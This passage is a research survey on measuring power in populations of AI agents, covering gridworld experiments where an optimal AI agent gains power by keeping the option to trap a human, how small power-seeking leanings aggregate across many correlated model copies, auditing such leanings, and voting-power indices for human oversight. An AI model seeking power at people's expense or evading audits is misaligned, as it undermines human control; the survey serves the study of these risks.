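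P counts only human power, so it can rise while AI agents gain more power than people do. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a research robot whose findings are partly useful to people but more useful to the robot. Whether this difference matters depends on what people need the power for, as in the earlier case of the growing computing pool.

They also mention, but do not develop, the idea of measuring a group's power directly by which shared goals its members could attain together. This measure would distinguish 1,000 AI agents that can coordinate from 1,000 that cannot, even if every agent had the same power on its own.

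## Gridworld experiments with one human and one AI agent

Stavrianos's version of POWER covers games with a single round. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied a version for repeated moves on small grids shared by two agents (simonsdsuo is the forum name of Simon Suo). Their series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, examines whether AI systems that learn faster than humans will compete with them by default. Both agents in the experiments are simple programs, not people or language models, and one plays the part of the human.

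### Who learns first

In each step, both agents move to a neighbouring cell or stay where they are. A state records both positions, so a three-by-three grid has 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each agent's reward function gives every joint state a random number between 0 and 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H for the human and R_A for the AI agent, from a joint distribution D.
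2. Find the human's optimal policy π_H for R_H while the AI agent moves at random. This represents a person who learned how to live before the AI agent existed.
3. Freeze π_H and find the AI agent's optimal policy π_A for R_A, given how the human now behaves.
4. Work out what each agent earns from every joint state when both follow these policies, and average over many pairs of reward functions.

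The two definitions are then

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)],

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_A(s, γ) − R_A(s)],

where V_H and V_A are the discounted rewards that the human and the AI agent collect from joint state *s* under π_H and π_A.

Fixing the order of learning avoids the problem of multiple Nash equilibria, because each pair of reward functions leads to one pair of policies, apart from ties. But the two formulas measure different things. POWER_A is the best the AI agent can do against the human's actual behaviour, as in Stavrianos's definition. POWER_H is how well the human does by keeping the same policy after the AI agent has adapted to it. A human who could learn again might do better, so POWER_H can understate what the human can achieve.

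Two correlations summarise the results. The goal correlation β_HA compares the agents' rewards, and the POWER correlation α_HA compares their POWER across all joint states. If α_HA is negative, states that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

### Results on the small grid

When the two agents always have the same reward function (β_HA = 1), they receive the same rewards at the same time, so their POWER is identical in every state and α_HA must be 1. The human then has slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI agent in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI agent in a corner (0.914). With a shared goal, the human benefits more when the agent that has adapted to the other holds the central position.

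With independent goals (β_HA = 0), the human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI agent is in a corner. The AI agent also has the most POWER in the centre, but the human's position hardly affects it. The correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, so a linear prediction from the AI agent's POWER would account for about a quarter of the variation in the human's. Harris and Suo call this negative correlation instrumental misalignment by default, because the agents value states in opposed ways even though their goals are statistically unrelated.

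To study partly aligned goals, the experimenters gave both agents the same reward function with probability β_HA and independent ones otherwise. The POWER correlation reached zero at a β_HA of about 0.2. At that value, the agents' goals are identical in about one draw out of five and unrelated in the rest, so the result doesn't describe an AI agent that shares a fifth of the human's goal. When the goals are unrelated, the opposition is as strong as before, even though the correlation averaged over all draws is zero.

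A high goal correlation can also be dangerous. Suppose the human gives 100 states rewards from 0 to 99, and the AI agent has the same rewards except that it gives 100 to the human's worst state. The correlation is 0.94, but an optimal AI agent that can reach any state will head for the human's worst one. For this reason, according to the series, a correlation coefficient is not a usable measure of alignment in real applications.

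### Goals about where the other agent stands

The agents on the small grid can pass through each other, so neither can block the other. They affect each other only through their rewards, which depend on both agents' positions. When the AI agent moves, the reward changes for every cell the human could move to.

If each agent cared only about its own cell, its POWER would depend only on its own position. The correlation between the human's POWER and the AI agent's across all 81 combinations of positions would then be zero. The −0.5 correlation therefore comes entirely from goals that depend on the other agent's position.

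A one-round game shows how such goals produce the effect. The human and the AI agent each choose left or right, which gives four outcomes, and each agent's rewards for the four are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The human chooses first, expecting the AI agent to move at random, and the AI agent then responds. Either agent may also be stuck in one known position. POWER is then simply the average reward:

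| Who can choose | Human's POWER | AI agent's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| Only the human | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Only the AI agent | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation across the four rows is about −0.17. As on the grid, the AI agent's POWER doesn't depend on the human's freedom, but the human's POWER falls when the AI agent is free to choose. If the AI agent is stuck, the human picks the better of two known rewards. If it is free, each of the human's choices could lead to either of two rewards, so the human can only pick the pair with the better average.

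The AI agent doesn't act against the human in this game. An AI agent that moved at random would leave the human exactly as badly off, because independent goals make its choice random from the human's point of view. Unpredictability alone can therefore make α_HA negative. It may not fully explain the result on the grid, where the human's frozen policy responds to the AI agent's position, which lets the AI agent steer the human. Separating the two effects would require comparing the human's POWER beside an optimized AI agent with its POWER beside a random one, which can't be done from a correlation across states.

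People sometimes have goals of this kind, as when a driver cares whether another car is in her parking space. But the agents in the opening case mostly need accounts and computing time, and other agents matter to them because those agents use up these resources. In the small grid, neither agent can use up a resource the other needs, so the grid gives little evidence about this kind of competition.

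### Blocking in the maze

The next experiment used a maze with 31 cells, or 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. The goals were again independent. Harris and Suo compared agents that can share a cell with agents that can't, which makes standing in someone's way possible and reduces the number of joint states to 930. The POWER correlations were:

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
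|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the opposition between the human's POWER and the AI agent's was weaker when the two couldn't share a cell. In one pair of states, the human stands in the same cell while the AI agent is either in a corridor cell next to the human or at a junction further away, where the AI agent has more options. When the agents can share a cell, the human's POWER is 0.680 with the AI agent next to it and 0.653 with the AI agent at the junction. When they can't, the figures are 0.640 and 0.651, because an AI agent next to the human blocks its way. Blocking reduces both agents' POWER when they are close together, so both do better in states that keep them apart.

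For far-sighted agents, blocking made the opposition stronger. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. The AI agent has the most POWER when the human is in that corridor and the AI agent is two steps from being able to seal it. The human has much less POWER in those states. The AI agent's advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the researchers raised γ above about 0.9, although they call this observation anecdotal.

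In this maze, the AI agent has more POWER when it keeps the option of trapping the human open than when it actually traps the human. Harris explained in reply to a reader that an agent has to stand at the mouth of the corridor to block it, which limits its own movement. The AI agent will use the trap for some goals and not for others, and POWER doesn't measure how often.

The corridor is the best example in these experiments of Turner and colleagues' conjecture that a far-sighted optimal agent gains POWER at someone else's expense. But foresight did not always make conflict worse. When the agents could share a cell, the far-sighted pair was less opposed than the short-sighted pair, and when they couldn't, the two pairs' correlations were the same to two decimal places.

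### Replication and a later relative

In October 2022, Gladstone AI released the code as POWERplay, with functions that reproduce every figure in the series. The company hoped that a graduate student with some Python experience could start reproducing the results within an hour and produce new ones within a week. Nobody seems to have replicated the results or published work using the code since then. The release drew little discussion, and LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* listing shows no comments on it.

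Harris and Suo present their results as examples, not as a systematic study, and had room for only a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They think instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust, but say they could be wrong and ask for a more methodical test. They also used only uniformly distributed rewards, while real rewards are often rare and very unequal. In early tests, the results changed considerably when the AI agent followed a fixed pattern, rather than moving at random, while the human learned.

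Yang and colleagues' gridworlds are the most similar recent experiments. Their agents can also block each other, but the simulated user and bystander each have their own goal cell. When the assistant inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it, the bystander lost empowerment in 49% to 96% of the layouts. In some runs where the assistant maximised the user's empowerment instead, it moved boxes to create a narrow gap and stood in it, much as the AI agent could in the maze. In others, it left a bystander shut in a corner because freeing the bystander would not have increased the user's empowerment.

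This suggests that blocking can harm others even when goals concern only one's own position. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages imply. The paper's definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant whose effect was as likely to be good as bad would still score about 50%. Only one of the eight conditions is far above that, at 96%, and in that condition the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time. This experiment also has the same gap as the earlier one, because the bystander never adapts.

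### Two weak learners

The corridor result in the maze depends on the AI agent being fully optimal and the human being unable to respond to it. A human who learned again after the AI agent arrived could avoid the corridor, or leave before the AI agent came close. Neither condition holds in the populations in question, which consist of weak optimizers that all keep adapting.

A weak AI agent might also fail to keep the corridor shut. If it chooses anew at each step and stays 55% of the time, it has about a 0.25% chance of staying for ten steps in a row. But an agent that picks a plan almost at random and then carries it out competently could hold the position as long as an optimal one. A far-sighted agent that follows the logit rule and compares total rewards could too, because differences in reward add up over time and offset much of its weakness.

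The POWER correlation is a poor measure of how much weak optimization helps. Suppose both agents in the one-round game follow the logit rule with λ = 0.2. The AI agent's freedom now lowers the human's POWER from about 0.508 to 0.504, a loss of 0.004 instead of 0.05. Yet α_HA falls from −0.17 to −0.30, which looks like more opposition. A correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the differences in POWER, so it can stay strongly negative even when they are tiny.

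It misleads in the other direction when there are many agents. Scale each agent's POWER so that its variance across states is 1. If there are *n* agents and the average correlation between pairs is ᾱ, the variance of their total is

n + n(n − 1)ᾱ.

A variance can't be negative, so the average correlation ᾱ is at least −1/(n − 1). That limit is −0.5 for three agents but about −0.001 for 1,000. Agents that divide up a fixed pool reach the limit if their shares vary equally, and every unit one of them gains is a unit the others lose. Agents in a large population can therefore be complete rivals even when their pairwise correlation is near zero. For a human facing 999 AI agents, it is more informative to correlate the human's holdings with the AI agents' combined holdings, which gives −1 in the fixed pool.

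A better test would use the maze with blocking and give each agent a goal that concerns only its own cell. Both agents would follow the logit rule and take turns learning until their behaviour settled. They would repeat this from several starting points, in case the result depended on where they started. Heitzig and Potham (2025) already use some of this setup in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their simulated humans act partly from habit and partly by the logit rule, and their AI agent also optimizes only softly. But they too compute the human's behaviour before the AI agent's, to avoid multiple equilibria, so having the agents take turns learning would be new.

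The experiments should mainly measure how much POWER the human loses, in units of reward, compared with sharing the maze with an AI agent that moves at random. Researchers could vary λ from 0.2 to 20, applying the noise to single steps in some runs and to whole plans in others. If the loss disappears at low λ in both cases, the corridor result probably depends on strong optimization. If the loss remains even at low λ when the noise applies to plans, then that kind of noise does little to stop an agent from blocking people.

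The same run would quickly require much more computation as agents were added. With blocking, the maze has 930 joint states for two agents, 26,970 for three and 755,160 for four, so exact calculations of this kind are feasible only for very small groups.

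## How slight tendencies add up across many agents

If 1,000 agents each keep their account 55% of the time, about 550 accounts stay open, compared with 500 if the agents chose at random. It is tempting to conclude that slight leanings towards power add up to a lot of power in a large population. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The leanings share a direction.
- They do not cancel out, either by chance or because the agents influence one another.
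- The agents can hold and use their gains together.
- Nobody corrects the lean.

A million such agents would still keep about 55% of their accounts, so adding agents doesn't strengthen the tendency. A larger population has more accounts, and if the agents choose independently, the share they keep is more predictable.

### When a lean exceeds chance

Suppose each of N independent agents takes the option-preserving action with probability 1/2 + ε. On average, Nε more agents take it than if they all chose at random. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √N/2. The lean is larger than one standard deviation when

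Nε > √N/2, or N > 1/(4ε²).

With the five-point lean, this takes just over 100 agents. The weak optimizers at the fork with λ = 1 had an ε of 1/24 if they expected to choose well later and 1/96 if they didn't, so the thresholds are 144 and 2,304 agents. At λ = 0.2, they rise to 3,600 and 1.44 million. One standard deviation is also a small shift, because chance alone pushes the number at least that far above its average about one time in six. A shift of two standard deviations takes four times as many agents.

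Real agents may not choose independently. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the standard deviation of the share that takes the action is about

½√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

As the population grows, the second term under the root shrinks, but ρ stays the same. So if √ρ is above 2ε, chance variation is larger than the lean however many agents there are. For the five-point lean, this happens when ρ is above 0.01. For an ε of 1/96, it happens when ρ is above about 0.0004.

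With 1,000 agents that each keep their account 55% of the time, the numbers are:

| Correlation ρ | Expected accounts kept | Standard deviation | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 550 | 52 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 550 | 158 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 550 | 416 | 1.4 |

The last column is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the average of these N agents. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, and the lean stands out from chance only if this number is above 1/(4ε²).

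Correlation doesn't change the expected number of accounts, but at ρ = 0.7 the agents may keep almost all their accounts on one occasion and close almost all on another. For someone worried about the worst case, this variation matters more than the 50 extra accounts.

### Copies as one repeated draw

Copies of one model share a goal, so their choices are correlated even if their random errors are independent. The fork shows how much this correlation matters, though the calculation again applies the logit rule and is not a published result.

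Suppose a company runs a very large number of copies of an agent, all with the same randomly drawn goal. Each copy only weakly favors the better branch at the fork but expects to choose well later. The copies' random errors average out, so the share going right approaches 1/2 + λΔ/4, where Δ is the advantage of going right under that goal. Over all possible goals, Δ has a mean of 1/6 and a standard deviation of √5/6. The share going right therefore exceeds 1/2 by an average of λ/24, with a standard deviation of √5 · λ/24. This standard deviation is about 2.2 times the average excess, whatever λ is, and more copies don't reduce it because they all share the same goal.

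Going right has the advantage under two-thirds of goals, so in a large enough population of copies, the majority goes right with probability 2/3, as often as a single optimal agent does. Under a goal that favors going right, if λ is 0.2 and Δ is 0.3, each copy goes right 51.5% of the time, but a majority of 10,000 copies goes right about 99.9% of the time. If the majority's choice decided the outcome for everyone, these weak copies would together act like one strong optimizer.

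Adding copies of a model averages out the noise in how they pursue their goal, but the copies still share one randomly drawn goal. To see the average lean across goals, we would need more models with independently drawn goals. With many copies of each model, the lean exceeds one standard deviation once there are more than five models. If the agents expect to choose just as weakly later, reaching that point takes about 1,800 models at λ = 0.2.

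Thorstad's objection to counting goals applies here too. If common training methods incline every model to keep resources, adding models won't average that inclination away.

### Systematic and random errors

Whether copies of real models average out depends on how much of their behaviour is systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this for errors. They sampled each model at least 30 times per question and divided its error into bias, the error that remains in its average answer, and variance, the scatter around that average. They tested 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

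The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. On easy questions, this share was smaller for larger models, but on the hardest questions it stayed the same or grew with model size. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

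That conclusion is about individual systems and may not hold for populations. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. Suppose 90% of one copy's squared error is variance and 10% is bias. If the answers of 100 copies are averaged, bias makes up about 92% of the remaining squared error. A population can therefore be much more consistent than any of its members. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for a single agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo its actions and try again. But if many copies do similar jobs at the same time and only their total effect matters, their actions are averaged without anyone arranging it.

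A much larger experiment shows how little averaging answers can reduce error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. They separated each model's average error on a question from the remaining error of each answer. The remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between copies in the same team (correlations of −0.010 to 0.032). But the average error, which averaging the copies' answers does not remove, accounted for about 91% of the variance for the median model.

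Thirty copies therefore counted as only about 1.1 independent ones. Combining their answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with 74–79% if the copies had also been unbiased on each question. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. Using different models helped only a little, partly because every model's estimated overall bias in the main experiment was in the same direction.

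Training can strengthen this uniformity. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to questions. The correlation between the copies' errors was about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were hardly better. In another model family, training on people's preferences between answers raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Across four different models, the correlation was 0.40. This small workshop study used questions about common misconceptions, which probably made the correlations higher than they would be on other questions.

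Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two sets of exam results. In the smaller set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

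The best counterargument is that agreement on errors may only show that some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two sets of exam results that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But the estimate depended on which models they included. OpenAI's models looked uncorrelated when analysed alone, because the method treated whatever they all got wrong as difficult. Correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They can't tell whether the models' errors are really correlated or the questions are just hard.

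Agents might all keep their accounts because they share a quirk or because the situation makes that the obvious choice. Either way, the accounts stay open. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because using a mixture of models could dilute a quirk but would not change the situation.

### From shared errors to shared choices

Errors on exam questions are only indirect evidence about choices that affect an agent's power. Two experiments from late 2026 provide more direct evidence because they measure how often copies take the same action, though neither involves accounts or budgets.

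Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to pick one of two letters with a stated probability, starting a new conversation each time. The models picked a letter in 99–100% of replies when its stated probability was 2/3, and in fewer than 4% when it was 1/3. They could reason before answering but had no source of random numbers. When Foster gave them one, all six came close to the stated probabilities.

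Foster also had the models play a version of matching pennies. When neither action had an obvious advantage, Gemma 4, as the first player, always chose whichever action came first in the prompt (1,440 of 1,440 replies). Each action's overall share was close to half only because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts.

This is a reason to doubt that language models follow the logit rule separately in each decision. An agent that keeps its account in 55% of varied tests might keep it every time in 55% of situations and never in the rest. Copies facing the same situation would then all do the same thing, and ρ would be close to 1. An agent with a slight preference might also act on it every time, which would make its tendency strong.

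Copies of a model can make correlated choices even when the average rate of each choice looks right. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four copies that could not communicate. Each copy decided whether to participate, and the group did best if about a third of its members did. With private random identifiers, copies of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved almost independently. When all four copies had the same identifier, the average participation rate didn't change, but 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices.

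The models' answers fit a simple rule of taking part if the identifier, read as a number, falls in the lowest third of its range. Telling the copies to choose independently lowered unanimity only to 61% and 69%. Checking each agent's participation rate would not have revealed the problem, which was that the agents' choices were correlated.

### When agents influence one another

The agents considered so far share goals or inputs but don't react to one another. If they do react, a slight tendency can grow, disappear or change direction.

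De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of copies that each saw everyone's opinion and then chose one of two opinions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. In nearly all cases, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the formula

P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m is the majority's margin, which ranges from −1 to 1, h is the agent's own bias, and β is how strongly the majority influences the agent. This is another form of the logit rule, in which an option's value depends on how many others choose it.

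Suppose each agent decides this way and has a 55% chance of keeping its account when the others are evenly split. With β = 0.5, a large population would settle at about 60% keeping their accounts. With β = 1.5, a population that started evenly split would settle at about 95%. With the same β, if nearly all the agents started out closing their accounts, only about 10% would end up keeping them, despite each agent's slight tendency to keep its account.

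The simulations with language models show the same kind of lock-in. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group could get stuck on the opinion it was biased against. In one case, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept the new opinion. The agents in these simulations only stated opinions, though, and an agent that would lose its budget by following the others might conform less.

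In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which pairs of copies of a language model score points by choosing the same word. They measured each model's choices after every possible recent history, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where there was none. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

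The direction also varied between models. Given the words "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" for two models and on "his" for two others, although the individual agents had started with nearly identical preferences. So even if single agents look alike in tests, we can't assume that their groups will lean the same way. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models play together, the stronger model's convention takes over. If leanings towards power spread in a similar way, the most influential model's leaning could matter more than the average leaning of all the agents.

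### Holding the gains and correcting the lean

Fifty extra accounts give a group little additional power if each agent can use only its own. Information is easier to share, because copying it takes nothing from anyone. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents found that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their isolated test environments, and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, but the wiki kept their messages for later agents. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) shows that simple copying reproduces most of what the agents built together.

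The agents pooled their gains by copying one another, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. The copying also made them easy to steer, because whoever wrote first set the conventions for the rest. Budgets and permissions are harder to pool, because agents need a way to transfer them or agree on their use. Similarity can also be a disadvantage when a task requires agents to do different things. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, groups with a shared identifier did worse than they would have if nobody had participated.

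Agents with only a slight lean toward keeping something are also unlikely to hold on to it over time, as with the weak agent blocking the corridor in the maze. If closing an account is permanent and every agent faces the same choice after each of ten jobs, only 2 or 3 of 1,000 agents would still have an account at the end, compared with about 1 if they had no lean. Gains accumulate only if losses are reversible, someone replaces the closed accounts, or the agents carry out plans more reliably than they choose them.

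People can also correct a slight lean with little effort. If an administrator closed one in every eleven of the 550 accounts, 500 would remain. Noticing the lean is harder, but a large population helps. With 1,000 independent agents, 550 is more than three standard deviations above 500, so an auditor who pooled the records could detect a lean that a few tests of one agent would miss. But the auditor would need to know that 500 was the right comparison.

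Correlation makes the auditor's task harder. If ρ were 0.7, a single round of 1,000 choices would give about as much information as one or two independent choices, so the auditor would have to compare many different situations. An AI auditor with the same tendency as the agents might also regard keeping an unneeded account as normal. Nobody has tested this, but Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

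### Can a population be one retargetable decision-maker?

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires a retargetable decision process, meaning one whose choice changes in a particular way when we permute its parameters. The definition doesn't require the process to be a single agent. They also attribute retargetability to the process that trains a policy, and power-seeking to the resulting policy. They don't discuss populations, so the following argument extends their definition and is not a published result.

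There is a strong case for treating copies of one model as one decision-maker, because a single training process sets every copy's goal and changing that goal redirects them all. In the fork example with agents that expect to choose well later, most of a large group of copies take the option that each copy is more likely to choose, so the two-to-one result for a single agent also holds for the majority.

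The same counting works for a mixture of models with different goals. Each agent's goal assigns a reward *x* to the left and rewards *y* and *z* to the right. When λ is small, more agents are expected to go left than right only if the sum of all the agents' *x* values exceeds the sum of their better rewards on the right. If we swap *x* and *y* in every goal of such a mixture, the right side is worth at least the old sum of *x* values and the left side is worth the old sum of *y* values, which was smaller, so more agents are now expected to go right. Swapping *x* and *z* has the same effect, and the two swaps never produce the same set of goals. So again, at least twice as many arrangements of the rewards favor right as favor left.

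But this result means little for a real mixed population, because it counts combinations of goals that no single decision would bring about. Nobody can permute all the agents' goals at once. If one company runs 100 of 1,000 agents and reverses its agents' lean from 55% to 45%, the expected number of accounts falls by only 10.

Influence between agents can make a population fail the test for retargetability. Suppose almost all the agents in the earlier population with β = 1.5 are closing their accounts. If they lean towards closing them, they continue. If we permute their goals so that they lean equally far towards keeping them, about 90% still close them, because each agent follows the majority. The population therefore fails the test, as does the agent that always goes to the ghost. It could pass if the permutation also reversed the agents' starting choices, but the theorem's count would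 then include histories as well as goals.

The theorem therefore applies most naturally to copies of one model that don't react much to one another. Even then, "most goals" refers to the goals the developer could have given all the copies. It doesn't mean that most copies will seek power under the goal they were given.

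## Voting-power indices applied to groups of AI agents

If three agents back one another up, none of them can stop the workflow alone, so each has zero power over it by Li and Dennis's measure. A power index is above zero here because it averages over what the other agents might do. If each agent is equally likely to be running or stopped, independently of the others, an agent determines whether the workflow runs only when the other two have both stopped. This happens a quarter of the time, so its power is 1/4. If the three are copies that always fail together, they count as a single voter with a power of 1.

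The indices come from the study of legislatures and federations. They apply most directly to AI agents that vote, such as the six that elect an allocator in some of Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds. They also suit systems where the result depends on whether enough members act, such as an electricity grid that fails when too many generators stop.

### Counting decisive votes

Lionel Penrose proposed the older of the two main measures of voting power in 1946. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, quote his definition of a voter's power as the amount by which the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. Penrose assumed that every other voter chooses yes or no independently and with equal probability.

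Let ψ be the probability that a voter is decisive, meaning that changing its vote would change the result. A decisive voter is always on the winning side. Any other voter is there half the time, so the overall chance is

ψ + (1 − ψ)/2 = 1/2 + ψ/2.

In 1952 Penrose doubled his measure, which made a voter's power simply ψ. Most researchers overlooked his work, and in the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at the same measure by counting combinations of votes. With *n* voters,

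ψᵢ = ηᵢ/2^(n−1),

where ηᵢ is the number of combinations of the other voters' votes in which voter *i* is decisive. The normalised Banzhaf index divides ηᵢ by the sum of all the voters' counts, so that the shares add up to 1.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced their index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Imagine that voters join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The pivotal voter is the one that turns the coalition from losing to winning, and a voter's index is the share of all orders in which it is pivotal:

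φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)!/n!

The sum covers every losing coalition that would win if voter *i* joined, and *s* is the number of voters in that coalition before *i* joins.

Suppose companies A, B and C run 50, 49 and 1 agents, which vote on how to spend a shared computing budget. Each company's agents all vote alike, and a proposal needs 51 votes. If the companies join a coalition one at a time, the pivotal company is the one whose votes bring the total to at least 51. A is pivotal in the four of six possible orders in which it joins second or third. If A joins first, the next company to join is pivotal.

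In the Banzhaf count, A is decisive in three of the four combinations of B's and C's votes, all but the one where both vote no. B is decisive only if A votes yes and C votes no, and C only if A votes yes and B votes no.

| Company | Votes | Shapley–Shubik | Penrose–Banzhaf (ψ) | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4/6 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| B | 49 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| C | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

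B and C have equal power because each can pass a proposal with A's support and neither can without it. B's 48 additional votes make no difference. An auditor who measured each company's influence by counting its agents would be badly wrong about both B and C.

### Influence and shares

Felsenthal and Machover argue that Penrose's measure concerns a voter's influence over the result, while the Shapley–Shubik index measures a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. The prize interpretation could suit agents voting on who gets a pool of computing credit, but it makes little sense for a vote on whether to install a software update that affects everyone.

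A member's share of voting power also doesn't show how much power the members have in total. In a committee of three, each member's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 whether decisions need a majority or unanimity. But a member's vote is decisive in half of the possible combinations of the other two votes under majority rule, and in only a quarter of them under unanimity.

The normalised Banzhaf index has the same limitation, as Felsenthal and Machover show with an example. Seven voters cast 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 11. If the largest voter takes over one of the single votes, it becomes decisive slightly more often (34/64 of the time instead of 33/64). Yet its normalised index falls from 11/23 to 17/36, because the four remaining one-vote voters each become decisive twice as often. If the voters were companies running agents, an auditor who tracked only the normalised index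 would conclude that the takeover had weakened the largest company.

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman separated the power to prevent a decision from the power to initiate one, a distinction that matters for human oversight. Suppose a proposal needs approval from a human supervisor and at least five of nine AI agents, and everyone votes at random. A quarter of proposals pass, and the supervisor could have stopped any of them. Her approval would have changed the result for only a third of the proposals that fail.

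These figures stay the same if the nine agents are copies that always vote the same way. Together, the copies have a ψ of 1/2, equal to the supervisor's. Each of nine independent agents would have a ψ of about 0.14.

### One bloc among many small voters

Suppose a bloc holds a share *w* of the votes, less than half, and a vast number of voters with tiny shares hold the rest. In *Values of Large Games II*, Milnor and Shapley call such a crowd an "ocean" because they assume it has no order or cohesion.

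In a random order, the bloc joins after a fraction *t* of the ocean, where *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The voters ahead of the bloc hold t(1 − w) of all votes. Under majority rule, the bloc is pivotal if

1/2 − w ≤ t(1 − w) < 1/2.

The values of *t* that satisfy this cover a range of length w/(1 − w), which is the bloc's Shapley–Shubik power. A bloc with a third of the votes is pivotal whenever it joins after one quarter of the ocean has joined but before three quarters has, so it has half the power.

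This result depends on how likely the bloc is to join at each point. In *Values of Mixed Games*, Hart finds that such games generally have infinitely many values, corresponding to the different ways of placing the large players in the ocean. For instance, a bloc of fast software agents with a third of the votes would never be pivotal if it always joined first.

Penrose's model can give a very different answer. Suppose a bloc of 100 faces 10,000 independent random voters. Their yes votes average 5,000, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50. A majority of all 10,100 votes is just over 5,050, so the bloc is decisive if the others cast between about 4,950 and 5,050 yes votes. That range is within one standard deviation of the average, so this happens about 68% of the time. With 1% of the votes, the bloc is on the winning side about 84% of the time.

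The bloc's Shapley–Shubik index is only 100/10,000, or 1%. The two numbers differ partly because one is a share and the other a probability, but the two approaches can still give very different results after normalising. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, considers a voter with 20% of the votes under a 50% threshold. As the number of small voters rises from 50 to 300, the large voter's normalised Banzhaf index rises from 48% to 99.9%, while its Shapley–Shubik index stays at about 25%.

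The deeper reason is that the approaches make different assumptions about how the small voters behave. Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that a voter's Shapley–Shubik index equals its probability of being decisive if all voters vote yes with the same probability *p*, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Roughly a fraction *p* of the 10,000 voters then vote yes, so a bloc of 100 is decisive only if *p* is within half a percentage point of 50%, which happens 1% of the time.

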